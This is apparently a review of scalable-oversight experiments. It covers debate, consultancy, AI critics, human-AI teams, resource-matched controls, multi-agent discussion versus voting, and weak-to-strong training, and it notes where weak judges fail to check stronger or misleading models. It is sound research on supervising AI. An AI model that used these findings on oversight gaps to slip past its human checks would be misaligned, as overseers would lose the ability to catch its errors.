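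The judge contributed little to that success. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer almost every time. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude usually agreed on the wrong answer, and accuracy fell to about 38%, compared with 57% for double consultancy. The method assumes honest consultants, so its success is stronger evidence that two models can correct each other than that a weak judge can supervise them.

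Debate's loss can't be attributed to rebuttal alone, because the prompts differed in other ways. They asked the independent consultants to repair weaknesses in their own cases, address a sceptical reader and finally explain their answer simply, whereas the debaters had to answer an opponent within 150 words per round. One consultant in each pair was also right about 65% of the time. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison between debate and disagreement resolution with a more even split, but they didn't repeat the comparison with double consultancy.

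### People who read both cases

Recchia and colleagues tried a similar idea with 192 people, who each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a language model before giving a final answer. Half first read two arguments by a model, one for each possible answer.

Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit, and their probability estimates were somewhat less accurate. But in an exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions the model got wrong when asked directly (p < 0.001), and in general they moved less towards the model's answer. With people, too, the second case seems most useful when the expert is mistaken, which by design happened on only one question in four.

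## The unassisted human and the model alone

Neither group in that experiment by Recchia and colleagues beat the model, which got 75% of the questions right when asked directly. Comparing the two groups can't show whether either improved on the model's accuracy.

An experiment in which a model helps a person reach a verdict needs three conditions: the person alone, the model alone, and the two together.

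### What each arm rules out

The human-alone arm serves the same purpose as the judge-alone baseline. Without the model-alone arm, researchers may credit people with good judgment when those people have only passed on the model's answers.

Suppose people and a model answer the same 100 two-choice questions. Working alone, the people get 55 right and the model gets 75. Their combined score depends on how the people use the model.

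| How people use the model | Combined score | Gain over people alone | Gain over model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it on a random four-fifths of questions | 71 | +16 | −4 |
| Follow it on every question | 75 | +20 | 0 |
| Answer what they know, follow it on the rest | 77.5 | +22.5 | +2.5 |

A study whose only control was the unassisted human would show a large gain in every row. But in the first two rows, people do not evaluate anything, and the model would have done as well or better without them.

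In the last row, people know 10 of the answers and would guess the other 90, which gives them 55 when they work alone. With the model, they keep their 10 and take its answers to the rest, of which 67.5 are right on average. In general:

combined accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

*k* is the share of questions people can answer, and *m* is the model's accuracy, assumed to be the same on questions they can and can't answer. The gain over the model is *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions that people can answer and the model gets wrong. This gain shrinks as models improve, and people can achieve it without being able to judge the model's reasoning. So even a team that beats both the unassisted human and the model alone may not be overseeing the model in any useful sense.

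### Readers with the story in front of them

In the earliest human studies of debate covered here, people both wrote and judged the arguments, so there was no model to test alone. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read stories from QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each using up to 500 characters plus one to three quotations. Then 194 crowd workers, who hadn't read the story, had 90 seconds to choose an answer.

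Unlike the judges in later debate studies, these workers could search the whole story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. The researchers split the results according to which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
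|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. Workers also favored the answer supported by more quotations. Each extra quotation made workers who saw arguments about 4 points more likely to pick the answer it supported.

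This condition is close to the control that later hidden-text studies lacked, in which the judge sees the quotations but not the debate. The result supports the suspicion that quotations account for much of debate's advantage over the judge alone. It isn't conclusive, because the opposing writers chose the quotations, and an ordinary search tool might have chosen worse ones.

The arguments in that study were independent. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The control group again had the story and the quotations. Judges could abstain, and partway through the researchers changed the scoring to penalize wrong answers more heavily.

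| Scoring | Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Original | Arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Stricter | No arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Stricter | Arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either scoring rule. With 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points. But the results show no sign of gains as large as those that appeared once researchers hid the story.

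### People with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran all three arms in 2022. Their participants answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level, and questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes for each. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that participants could question freely. After the researchers excluded two unusually strong participants, four remained for each task.

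| Condition | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People working with the model scored higher than either unassisted people or the model alone on both tasks. The lead over the model was about 18 points when Bowman and colleagues asked it directly for an answer, but 10 points when they had it reason step by step 20 times and picked the most promising attempt. They report the smaller lead. Their largest figure, a 36-point improvement over unassisted people, compares the votes of assisted people with the votes of unassisted people on the reading task. On the exam questions, four unassisted people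 voting together matched the best model score.

The arms also used different questions. Participants answered one set of 100 with the model and another set of 100 without it, while the model's score covered the whole validation set. Any of these differences could therefore shift by several points depending on which questions were chosen. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers could not, and may have learned from this when to trust the assistant. If so, they learned little, since accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

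Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for signs of how people used the model. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which would explain some of the gain.

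The formula above shows how much this strategy could raise scores. With four options per question, people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57.2%. If they instead took the model's direct answer on the rest, they would score 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, and people often half-know an answer. Still, people could have reached the observed score on these exam questions without any skill at cross-examining a model.

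The transcripts can't confirm this explanation. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so message counts would differ even if questioning the model helped.

On the reading task, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy, and the same calculation predicts 72%, below the observed 77%. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they had asked the model for passages and checked them against the story. This is closer to what oversight needs, because the people were verifying claims instead of choosing whom to believe. It worked because they could search the story themselves.

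Even with the model's help, participants were overconfident. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues describe participants accepting false claims because the model sounded confident and plausible.

### Finding flaws and reaching verdicts

A model can also help by criticising an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. They asked people to list every flaw they could find, either unaided or with eight criticisms written by the model. For one set of summaries, other people had planted a flaw meant to be hard to notice.

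People found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help, with standard errors of about 5 points each. The writers of the misleading summaries then judged whether each criticism was valid, to check for false alarms. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from unaided people and 71% of those from assisted people.

Assisted people made more invalid criticisms, although the share of criticisms that were invalid stayed nearly the same. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

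People who find more flaws don't necessarily reach more correct verdicts. Every summary in the planted-flaw test was flawed, so a person who called them all flawed without reading them would have been right every time. Saunders and colleagues had first tested verdicts by asking people to choose the better of two answers, with a panel of five unassisted people supplying the reference verdict. Criticisms written by people improved accuracy significantly. Criticisms written by the model produced small improvements that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the design because detecting an effect took too much labelling.

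The flaw-finding experiment had no model-alone arm, so it can't show whether people improved on the model's list. Another test by the same researchers, without human judges, suggests that the missing arm might have been strong. It measured how well the model could tell an honest summary from a misleading one. The model did better when it directly estimated whether a summary was flawed than when the estimate was based on its most helpful criticisms, so it could evidently detect some problems that it didn't put into words.

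McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) included a model-alone arm in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review computer code. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, with a median of five years' Python experience. In the team condition, a contractor started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who had written them.

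| Measure | Human alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found (Saunders and colleagues) | 27% | Not measured | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid (Saunders and colleagues) | 73% | Not measured | 71% |
| Serious bugs covered (McAleese and colleagues) | Fewest | Most | About as many as the model |
| Invented bugs and nitpicks (McAleese and colleagues) | Fewest | Most | In between |

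In the code study, the human-model team covered the bugs more thoroughly than the human alone, but no more thoroughly than the model alone. People contributed by reducing false alarms, which a measure of coverage alone would have missed. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they worked mainly as a filter.

But a developer can also filter without people by making the critic report fewer problems, which reduces both false alarms and real bugs caught. A fair model-alone control is therefore a curve showing how many real bugs the critic catches at each rate of false alarms. McAleese and colleagues drew this curve by varying how strongly their search procedure favored long reviews. The human-critic team did better than any point on it, making fewer false claims than the critic alone at the same level of thoroughness. Of the critique and question-answering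 experiments described here, this one has the best evidence that people added some judgment of their own.

The evidence for the curve comes from bugs that a contractor had already caught once, which tend to be easier for people to find. Contractors planted the study's other bugs and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, which tended to make this set harder for the critic. The critic still caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did.

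Every program in both sets contained a known bug, so the false alarms are extra complaints about faulty code. The study doesn't show how often a team would reject a correct program. A developer who uses the reviews as a training signal also needs to know this rate, because rejecting correct programs would teach the model to avoid writing them.

Another comparison in the study lacks a matched control group. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism did so in only 6% of cases. However, only the first group of answers had been selected by the critic as suspicious. Some of the difference comes from this selection, which is useful in itself but isn't evidence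 that people judge a given answer better after reading a criticism.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tried to repeat the success of Bowman and colleagues on questions where people would know little that the model didn't. They predicted that people who questioned the model would outscore it. Participants scored 55% before chatting with a version of GPT-3.5 and 71% afterward, significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007).

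The formula explains why the earlier success was hard to repeat. A score of 55% on two-option questions means people knew about 10% of the answers. Deferring to the model on all the others would have put them only 2.5 points above it. They actually scored the same as someone would by following the model on a random four-fifths of questions.

Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. The overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

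Whether this much scepticism is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. The table applies the same two rates, 82% and 38%, to models of different accuracy.

| Model is right on | Accepting every answer | People questioning the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of questions | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 68% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | −12 |

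With the most accurate model in the table, people would correct about 4 of its 10 mistakes per 100 questions and introduce 16 of their own. As the model improves, deferring to it leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected, while challenging it at the same rate introduces more. The real rates would also change, because people who knew that a model was right 90% of the time would presumably challenge it less, and so introduce fewer mistakes but also catch fewer.

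In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer by GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Roughly half also saw a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten researched the questions without help from AI.

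| Arm | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| People researching alone | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% | |
| People with GPT-4's answers | 74% | 4 points |
| People with its answers and research list | 73% | 6 points |

The research list made no significant difference (p = 0.19). In the first wave of participants it slightly lowered accuracy, from 74% to 72%. That disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer. Domain experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

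The averages are nearly the same, but the spread of scores suggests that people reached them differently. Anyone who accepts every answer from GPT-4 scores exactly 75%. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, the standard deviation of scores would be about 6 points. Among people who saw only GPT-4's answers, it was 4 points, as expected if most of them accepted the same answers.

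Among the ten participants who worked alone, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone with AI help. GPT-4's answers may have raised the scores of weaker participants and lowered those of stronger ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, especially as the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. The 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from about 64% to 82%.

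People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Several wrote that they had looked for evidence against the answer, found none, and counted this in its favor, which may be why their confidence rose. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues made a similar mistake when a consultant offered no evidence for the other side.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. They stress that they tried only simple protocols, and that their results provide little evidence about stronger ones such as debate over several rounds.

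### Human and AI combinations in general

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

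The average combines opposite results: combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better than people. Most of the experiments above fit this pattern. The model was the stronger partner in both of Recchia's main comparisons, and neither team beat it. On Bowman's exam questions, people scored the same as the model answering directly, and the combination scored higher. Bowman's reading task is an exception because the model was better than people, but the combination still beat it.

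Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks that involved making a decision, as reaching an oversight verdict does, and gains in tasks that involved creating content. However, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, so the average loss may partly reflect older systems that could give a prediction but couldn't discuss it.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this evidence using AI agents that find and screen new papers, extract the results and recompute the averages. As of October 2026, the human and model together performed worse than the better of the two alone, with an average effect of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This gap is somewhat larger than in 2024, although the two intervals overlap.

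Comparing a human-AI team with the better of its two members is slightly biased against the team, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited more from chance. If the person and the AI are equally good, the higher score will overstate their true ability by a little over half a standard error on average. In small experiments, this could account for part of the team's deficit. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the stronger arm in advance or by comparing the team with each arm separately.

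As models improve, the model alone more often outperforms the unassisted human. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, without special instructions, were far more accurate before reading any arguments than people were after reading a debate. The human-alone arm is the right control for testing whether debate helps people recognise the truth, and compared with that arm, debate helped. But someone who only wanted correct answers would have done far better by asking either model.

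## Matching time, words and compute

People who work with a model usually put more effort into a question than people who work alone. They have more to read, may think for longer, and may see several attempts at an answer. Any of these could make them more accurate even if the model's arguments were useless. The same problem arises when the judge is a model, because a debate uses far more computation than a single verdict. A time-matched control gives the unassisted condition the same amount of time, and an effort-matched control matches words, samples or computation.

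### Why one match upsets another

| What the researcher equalises | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Minutes per question | How much of the time goes on reading and how much on thinking |
| Words shown to the judge | How many of the words are evidence and how many are argument |
| Source text revealed | How much explanation comes with it |
| Number of model answers | The length of each answer, and how much the model reads before writing it |
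| Total tokens | Minutes, and the number of separate attempts |

Michael and colleagues gave their single consultant as much space per round as two debaters combined, but the consultancies ran for more rounds and revealed more of the story.

Matching is no easier with models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The control was nine independent answers from the same model. Both conditions produced nine answers and about the same amount of new text, but the copies that read one another's answers used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

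Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use the same total tokens as a discussion:

*n* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

*K* is the number of models, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the fraction of the tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the answers, and the second counts the reading of other models' answers from the previous round. With three models, three rounds and *r* = ½, *n* is 9 + 6 = 15. A control therefore needs nine independent answers to match the number of answers and fifteen to match the tokens.

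The control and the method don't always need to use exactly the same amount of a resource. If the control does as well as the method while using no more, the method has no advantage at that budget. If the method does better, that shows an advantage only if the control used at least as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that researchers should decide which resources to compare before they look at the results.

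### Three designs for human judges

Researchers can give both groups the same amount of time, as Bowman and colleagues did when they allowed five minutes per question with or without the model. This estimates what happens when help replaces some of the judge's own work. The estimate depends on the time limit. A long argument uses up much of the searching time when people have 90 seconds to search a story. With an hour, they can read the whole story and may not need the argument.

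Alternatively, researchers can let people take as long as they like and record the time. This estimates the full effect of offering help, including any change in how long people choose to work, and is the closest to ordinary use. The result is easy to interpret when people become both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised legal reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time per requirement by more than 25%, so extra time can't explain the gain in accuracy.

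Results are harder to interpret when help makes people slower. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes reviewers who checked 60 AI-generated video ads with and without a list of problems found by AI. With the list, a review took a median of 4.1 minutes, and the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Without it, a review took 2.9 minutes, and the average share of scenes marked was 26%. In unassisted reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes, the share was still only 35%, while the assisted majority marked 65% of scenes in the same ads.

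Time alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. But the reviewers chose when to take longer, presumably on ads that seemed to have more wrong with them, so the long reviews don't show what more time would do. Only assigning the time at random would show that. The percentages also measure how often reviewers found fault, not how often they were right.

The remaining option is to let people decide when to stop but penalize them for continuing, as Michael and colleagues did by deducting points for each extra round. This estimates how well people do under a particular penalty, and a different penalty could change which method does better. The penalty also works only if people care about it, and the judges in that study were paid by the hour, so continuing cost them no money.

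### Accuracy per item and accuracy per hour

Suppose a judge can work alone or read a debate first.

| | Alone | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question | 4 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| Questions per hour | 15 | 6 |
| Right verdicts per hour | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| Wrong verdicts per hour | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Debate is better per question, but working alone produces twice as many right verdicts per hour. Right verdicts per hour is a poor measure by itself because it ignores wrong verdicts. Someone who tossed a coin every ten seconds would average 180 right verdicts an hour on two-choice questions. If a wrong verdict does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, debate is also the better use of an hour.

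For a fixed set of questions, a fairer comparison spends the same amount of time on each question in both conditions. Three people working alone would take a combined 12 minutes. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time, compared with 85% for one person who spent 10 minutes with a debate. In practice people tend to make the same mistakes, so the vote would probably be somewhat less accurate.

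### Critique of critique against a vote

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, used voting in this way as a control for effort. They wanted to know whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking an answer is often easier than producing it. If so, people who can't check a piece of work directly might still supervise it by judging critiques of it, or critiques of those critiques.

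The participants were 32 graduates, who worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks. In the first stage, participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. In the critique stage, a participant read two of these answers, assessed them and gave their own answer. In the next stage, a participant read the two answers and two critiques of them, and again gave an answer. Participants did not have to side with anyone from an earlier stage.

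This chain's final answer uses five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and a critique of those critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a vote among five answers and with a vote among three critiques of the same two answers, also five pieces in total.

| Task | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
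| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critique of critiques beat a single answer by 12 to 24 points, but it beat the better of the two equal-effort votes, one of five answers and one of three critiques, by only 0 to 4 points. One question is worth 1.6 points, so in four of the five tasks that lead was one question or less. On average, critique of critiques led the vote of five answers by 4.5 points and the vote of three critiques by 1.6. This is some evidence that critiques are a better use of effort than more answers, but very little evidence that the second level of critique adds anything. Wen and colleagues also tried a third level on English reading and mathematics, where it led the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 and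 2.6 points, or about two questions each.

The conditions were matched by pieces of work rather than minutes, but the recorded times suggest that the matching was fair. In mathematics, the whole chain took an average of 74 minutes of people's time, compared with 73 for five answers. In Chinese reading, it took 74 minutes, compared with 89. The other three tasks fall between these two, so the critique chain had no advantage in time.

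In real oversight, a model would write the answers and the early critiques, and only the last stage would take a person's time. Wen and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on harder mathematics and English questions. People answering alone scored 44% and 34%, below both models. In 10 of 12 comparisons, when they reviewed the models' answers or critiques, they were more accurate than the work they read, by up to 9 points.

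This experiment didn't compare the human's answers with a vote among several model answers using equal effort, and such a vote might have done just as well. Adding levels didn't reliably help, since human accuracy fell between the second and third levels in three of the four combinations of model and subject. The average time per question reached 25 minutes in one condition despite a nominal limit of 20, so stating a time limit doesn't replace recording the time people actually use.

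Models did worse than people as critics of critiques. In most cases, their critiques at any level improved little, if at all, on their first answers. Wen and colleagues found improvements on a harder subset of questions, which a model got right in one to six of ten attempts. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% with one answer to 35.9% at the third level, while a vote of seven answers scored 31.2%. But choosing questions this way handicaps the vote, because a model's most common answer to such questions is often wrong.

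Another test shows more clearly what went wrong. After Qwen2.5-14B read two answers, its critique gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both were right, 1.1% when both were wrong, and 55.5% when only one was right. When the two answers agreed, the critique mostly gave the same answer. When they disagreed, it did little better than picking one at random.

### Discussion among equal models

Researchers have run many more equal-budget comparisons on multi-agent debate, a related method that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several models, often copies of one model, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote usually decides the result. "Discussion" is a better description, because no model has to defend an assigned answer and there is usually no weaker judge.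 Elasky and colleagues also distinguish it from debate before a judge. The natural control is self-consistency, sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the original experiments on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% after one round of discussion, using a total of six answers per problem.

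| Control | Accuracy | Discussion's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.7% | +6.5 points |
| Vote of three answers | 82.5% | +0.7 |
| Vote of six answers | 85.3% | −2.1 |

The vote of three matches the discussion in number of copies, and the vote of six matches it in number of answers. After a second round, discussion scored 83.0%, while a vote of nine answers scored 88.2%.

Two papers from 2025 tested whether this held more widely. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) tested five discussion methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six model calls per question. No method significantly beat a single answer with step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting also made better use of additional tokens than the discussion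 methods did.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussion among five models with a control taken from the same discussion, a vote of the models' first answers before any had read the others'. Across two models and seven benchmarks, a single answer averaged 67.0%, two rounds of discussion 71.5%, and the vote 74.7%. The vote used less compute than the discussion, which strengthens the case against discussion. The size of the vote's lead is less certain, because it falls from 3.1 points to about 1.2 when one arithmetic test is excluded.

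Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each participant adjusts its beliefs according to how many others gave each answer. Discussion then changes the average belief in the right answer only by chance. Voting does improve accuracy, because it turns a small lead for the right answer into a likely win. This explanation assumes that participants only count answers. If they could recognise a good argument, discussion would help. When Choi and colleagues stopped models from abandoning right answers, which requires knowing the answers in advance, discussion easily beat voting.

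Zhang and colleagues found that mixing two different models raised the score of the simplest discussion method to 76.7%, from an average of about 72% for the two models used separately. But they didn't compare this with a vote across the same two models. Ferreira and colleagues later ran that control for 80 teams of three different models, and discussion scored about 1 point lower than the vote.

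Their experiments with copies of a single model covered 23 models. Averaged over four tasks, one answer scored 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and a vote of nine 84.8%. In an earlier version of the comparison, discussion trailed the vote by 1.8 points, but the researchers then found that long discussions had exceeded the models' input limit. Fixing this brought the difference close to zero, which shows that a fault in the method being tested can make a control look too strong.

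Discussion between models still shows little advantage when experiments match tokens instead of the number of answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one model the same reasoning budget as a whole team on questions that require several linked facts. The single model was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. They also found that single Gemini models showed much less reasoning than the requested budget allowed, while teams showed more because they made several calls. A single model and a team given the same budget may therefore use different amounts of it.

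In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) counted reading and reasoning against the same limit, so tokens spent reading another model's answer could not be used for thinking. Voting matched or beat discussion in 93% of 980 settings. The gap was largest when the limit was tight and nearly disappeared when it was generous. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found that discussion did better than voting when each model had its own limit.

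In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, a multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, it had no lead when the control was a set of sampled answers instead.

### What carries over to a weak judge

These experiments test whether equally capable models answer questions better by discussing them than by voting. Because no weaker judge supervises a stronger model, the results are not evidence that debate fails at oversight.

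Voting improves accuracy only if the voters tend to be right. If a judge hasn't read the hidden story and guesses between two answers, a majority vote over a hundred guesses will still be right only half the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can't add information when all participants start with the same information, but this doesn't apply to hidden-text debates, where the experts know things the judge doesn't. Voting among strong models also doesn't protect against errors if the models share a mistake or are all trying to mislead, which is the case oversight most needs to handle.

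When the judge can see the whole problem, debate should have to beat a vote over the judge's own repeated verdicts that uses the same total number of tokens. The two-consultant control run by Elasky and colleagues does not test this, because it uses the extra computation for a second adviser.

Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams improved from 84.6% to 87.2% after reading one another's answers once, and that further rounds added nothing. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that one critique provides nearly all the benefit of a debate. In both cases, a control that matches the time, words or compute of a long exchange may be stricter than necessary, and researchers should test the short version too.

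### What a time-matched critique study should report

Critique experiments like those of Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues are good candidates for time matching, because an unassisted reviewer might find the same flaws with a few more minutes. A study of this kind should report:

- Accuracy for people alone, people with a critique and the critic alone, with people and questions assigned at random and at least two time limits, so that readers can see whether unassisted people catch up.
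- The minutes people actually spent on each question, including time spent reading the critique, and how often they hit the limit.
- The number of words shown, the amount of source text revealed, and all tokens used, including those for critiques that the researchers generated and discarded.
- The result of an equal-effort vote, using several unassisted people whose combined time matches that of one assisted person.
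- How often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, as well as right and wrong verdicts per hour.
- Which resource the researchers chose to match before seeing the results, and how far the others differed.

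## Training the strong model directly on weak labels

The control in a weak-to-strong experiment is another training run, usually naive fine-tuning, which trains the strong student on the weak supervisor's labels without correcting for their errors. Unlike the experiments described so far, weak-to-strong experiments involve no arguments and don't end with a judge's verdict.

### The procedure

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues compared three models: the weak supervisor, the strong student, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. For language tasks, they split the training examples into two halves. They trained the supervisor on correct labels for the first half, then used it to label the second half for the student, because its labels for examples it had trained on would have been unrealistically good.

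One of the smaller experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used image classifiers. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 images. The student, trained on those labels, was a classifier built on DINO, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the same classifier trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels.

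Burns and colleagues explain such results by what the student learned in pretraining. A large model may already be able to tell true statements from false ones, so the labels only have to show it that the task is to make this distinction. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, the student learns the task and avoids many of the mistakes.

### A finding and a baseline

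Naive fine-tuning produced the original finding that students outperform their supervisors even though the wrong labels aren't marked. It is also the baseline that any new training method has to beat.

Researchers who want to show that students can outperform their supervisors have an incentive to train the naive student well. Researchers who propose a new method benefit when the naive student does badly, and they may spend weeks tuning their own method while running the baseline only once, with settings from an earlier paper.

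Whether the student outperforms its weak supervisor depends on its pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of partly trained versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, as students. These students outperformed their supervisors only after enough pretraining.

### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. These results come from 2023 models, and today's models might give quite different ones.

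The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, all converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best next move in a puzzle. In preference modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a human rater had preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

| Task | Gap recovered by naive fine-tuning | Added method | Result with the added method |
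|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations | Higher by about 10 to 20 points |

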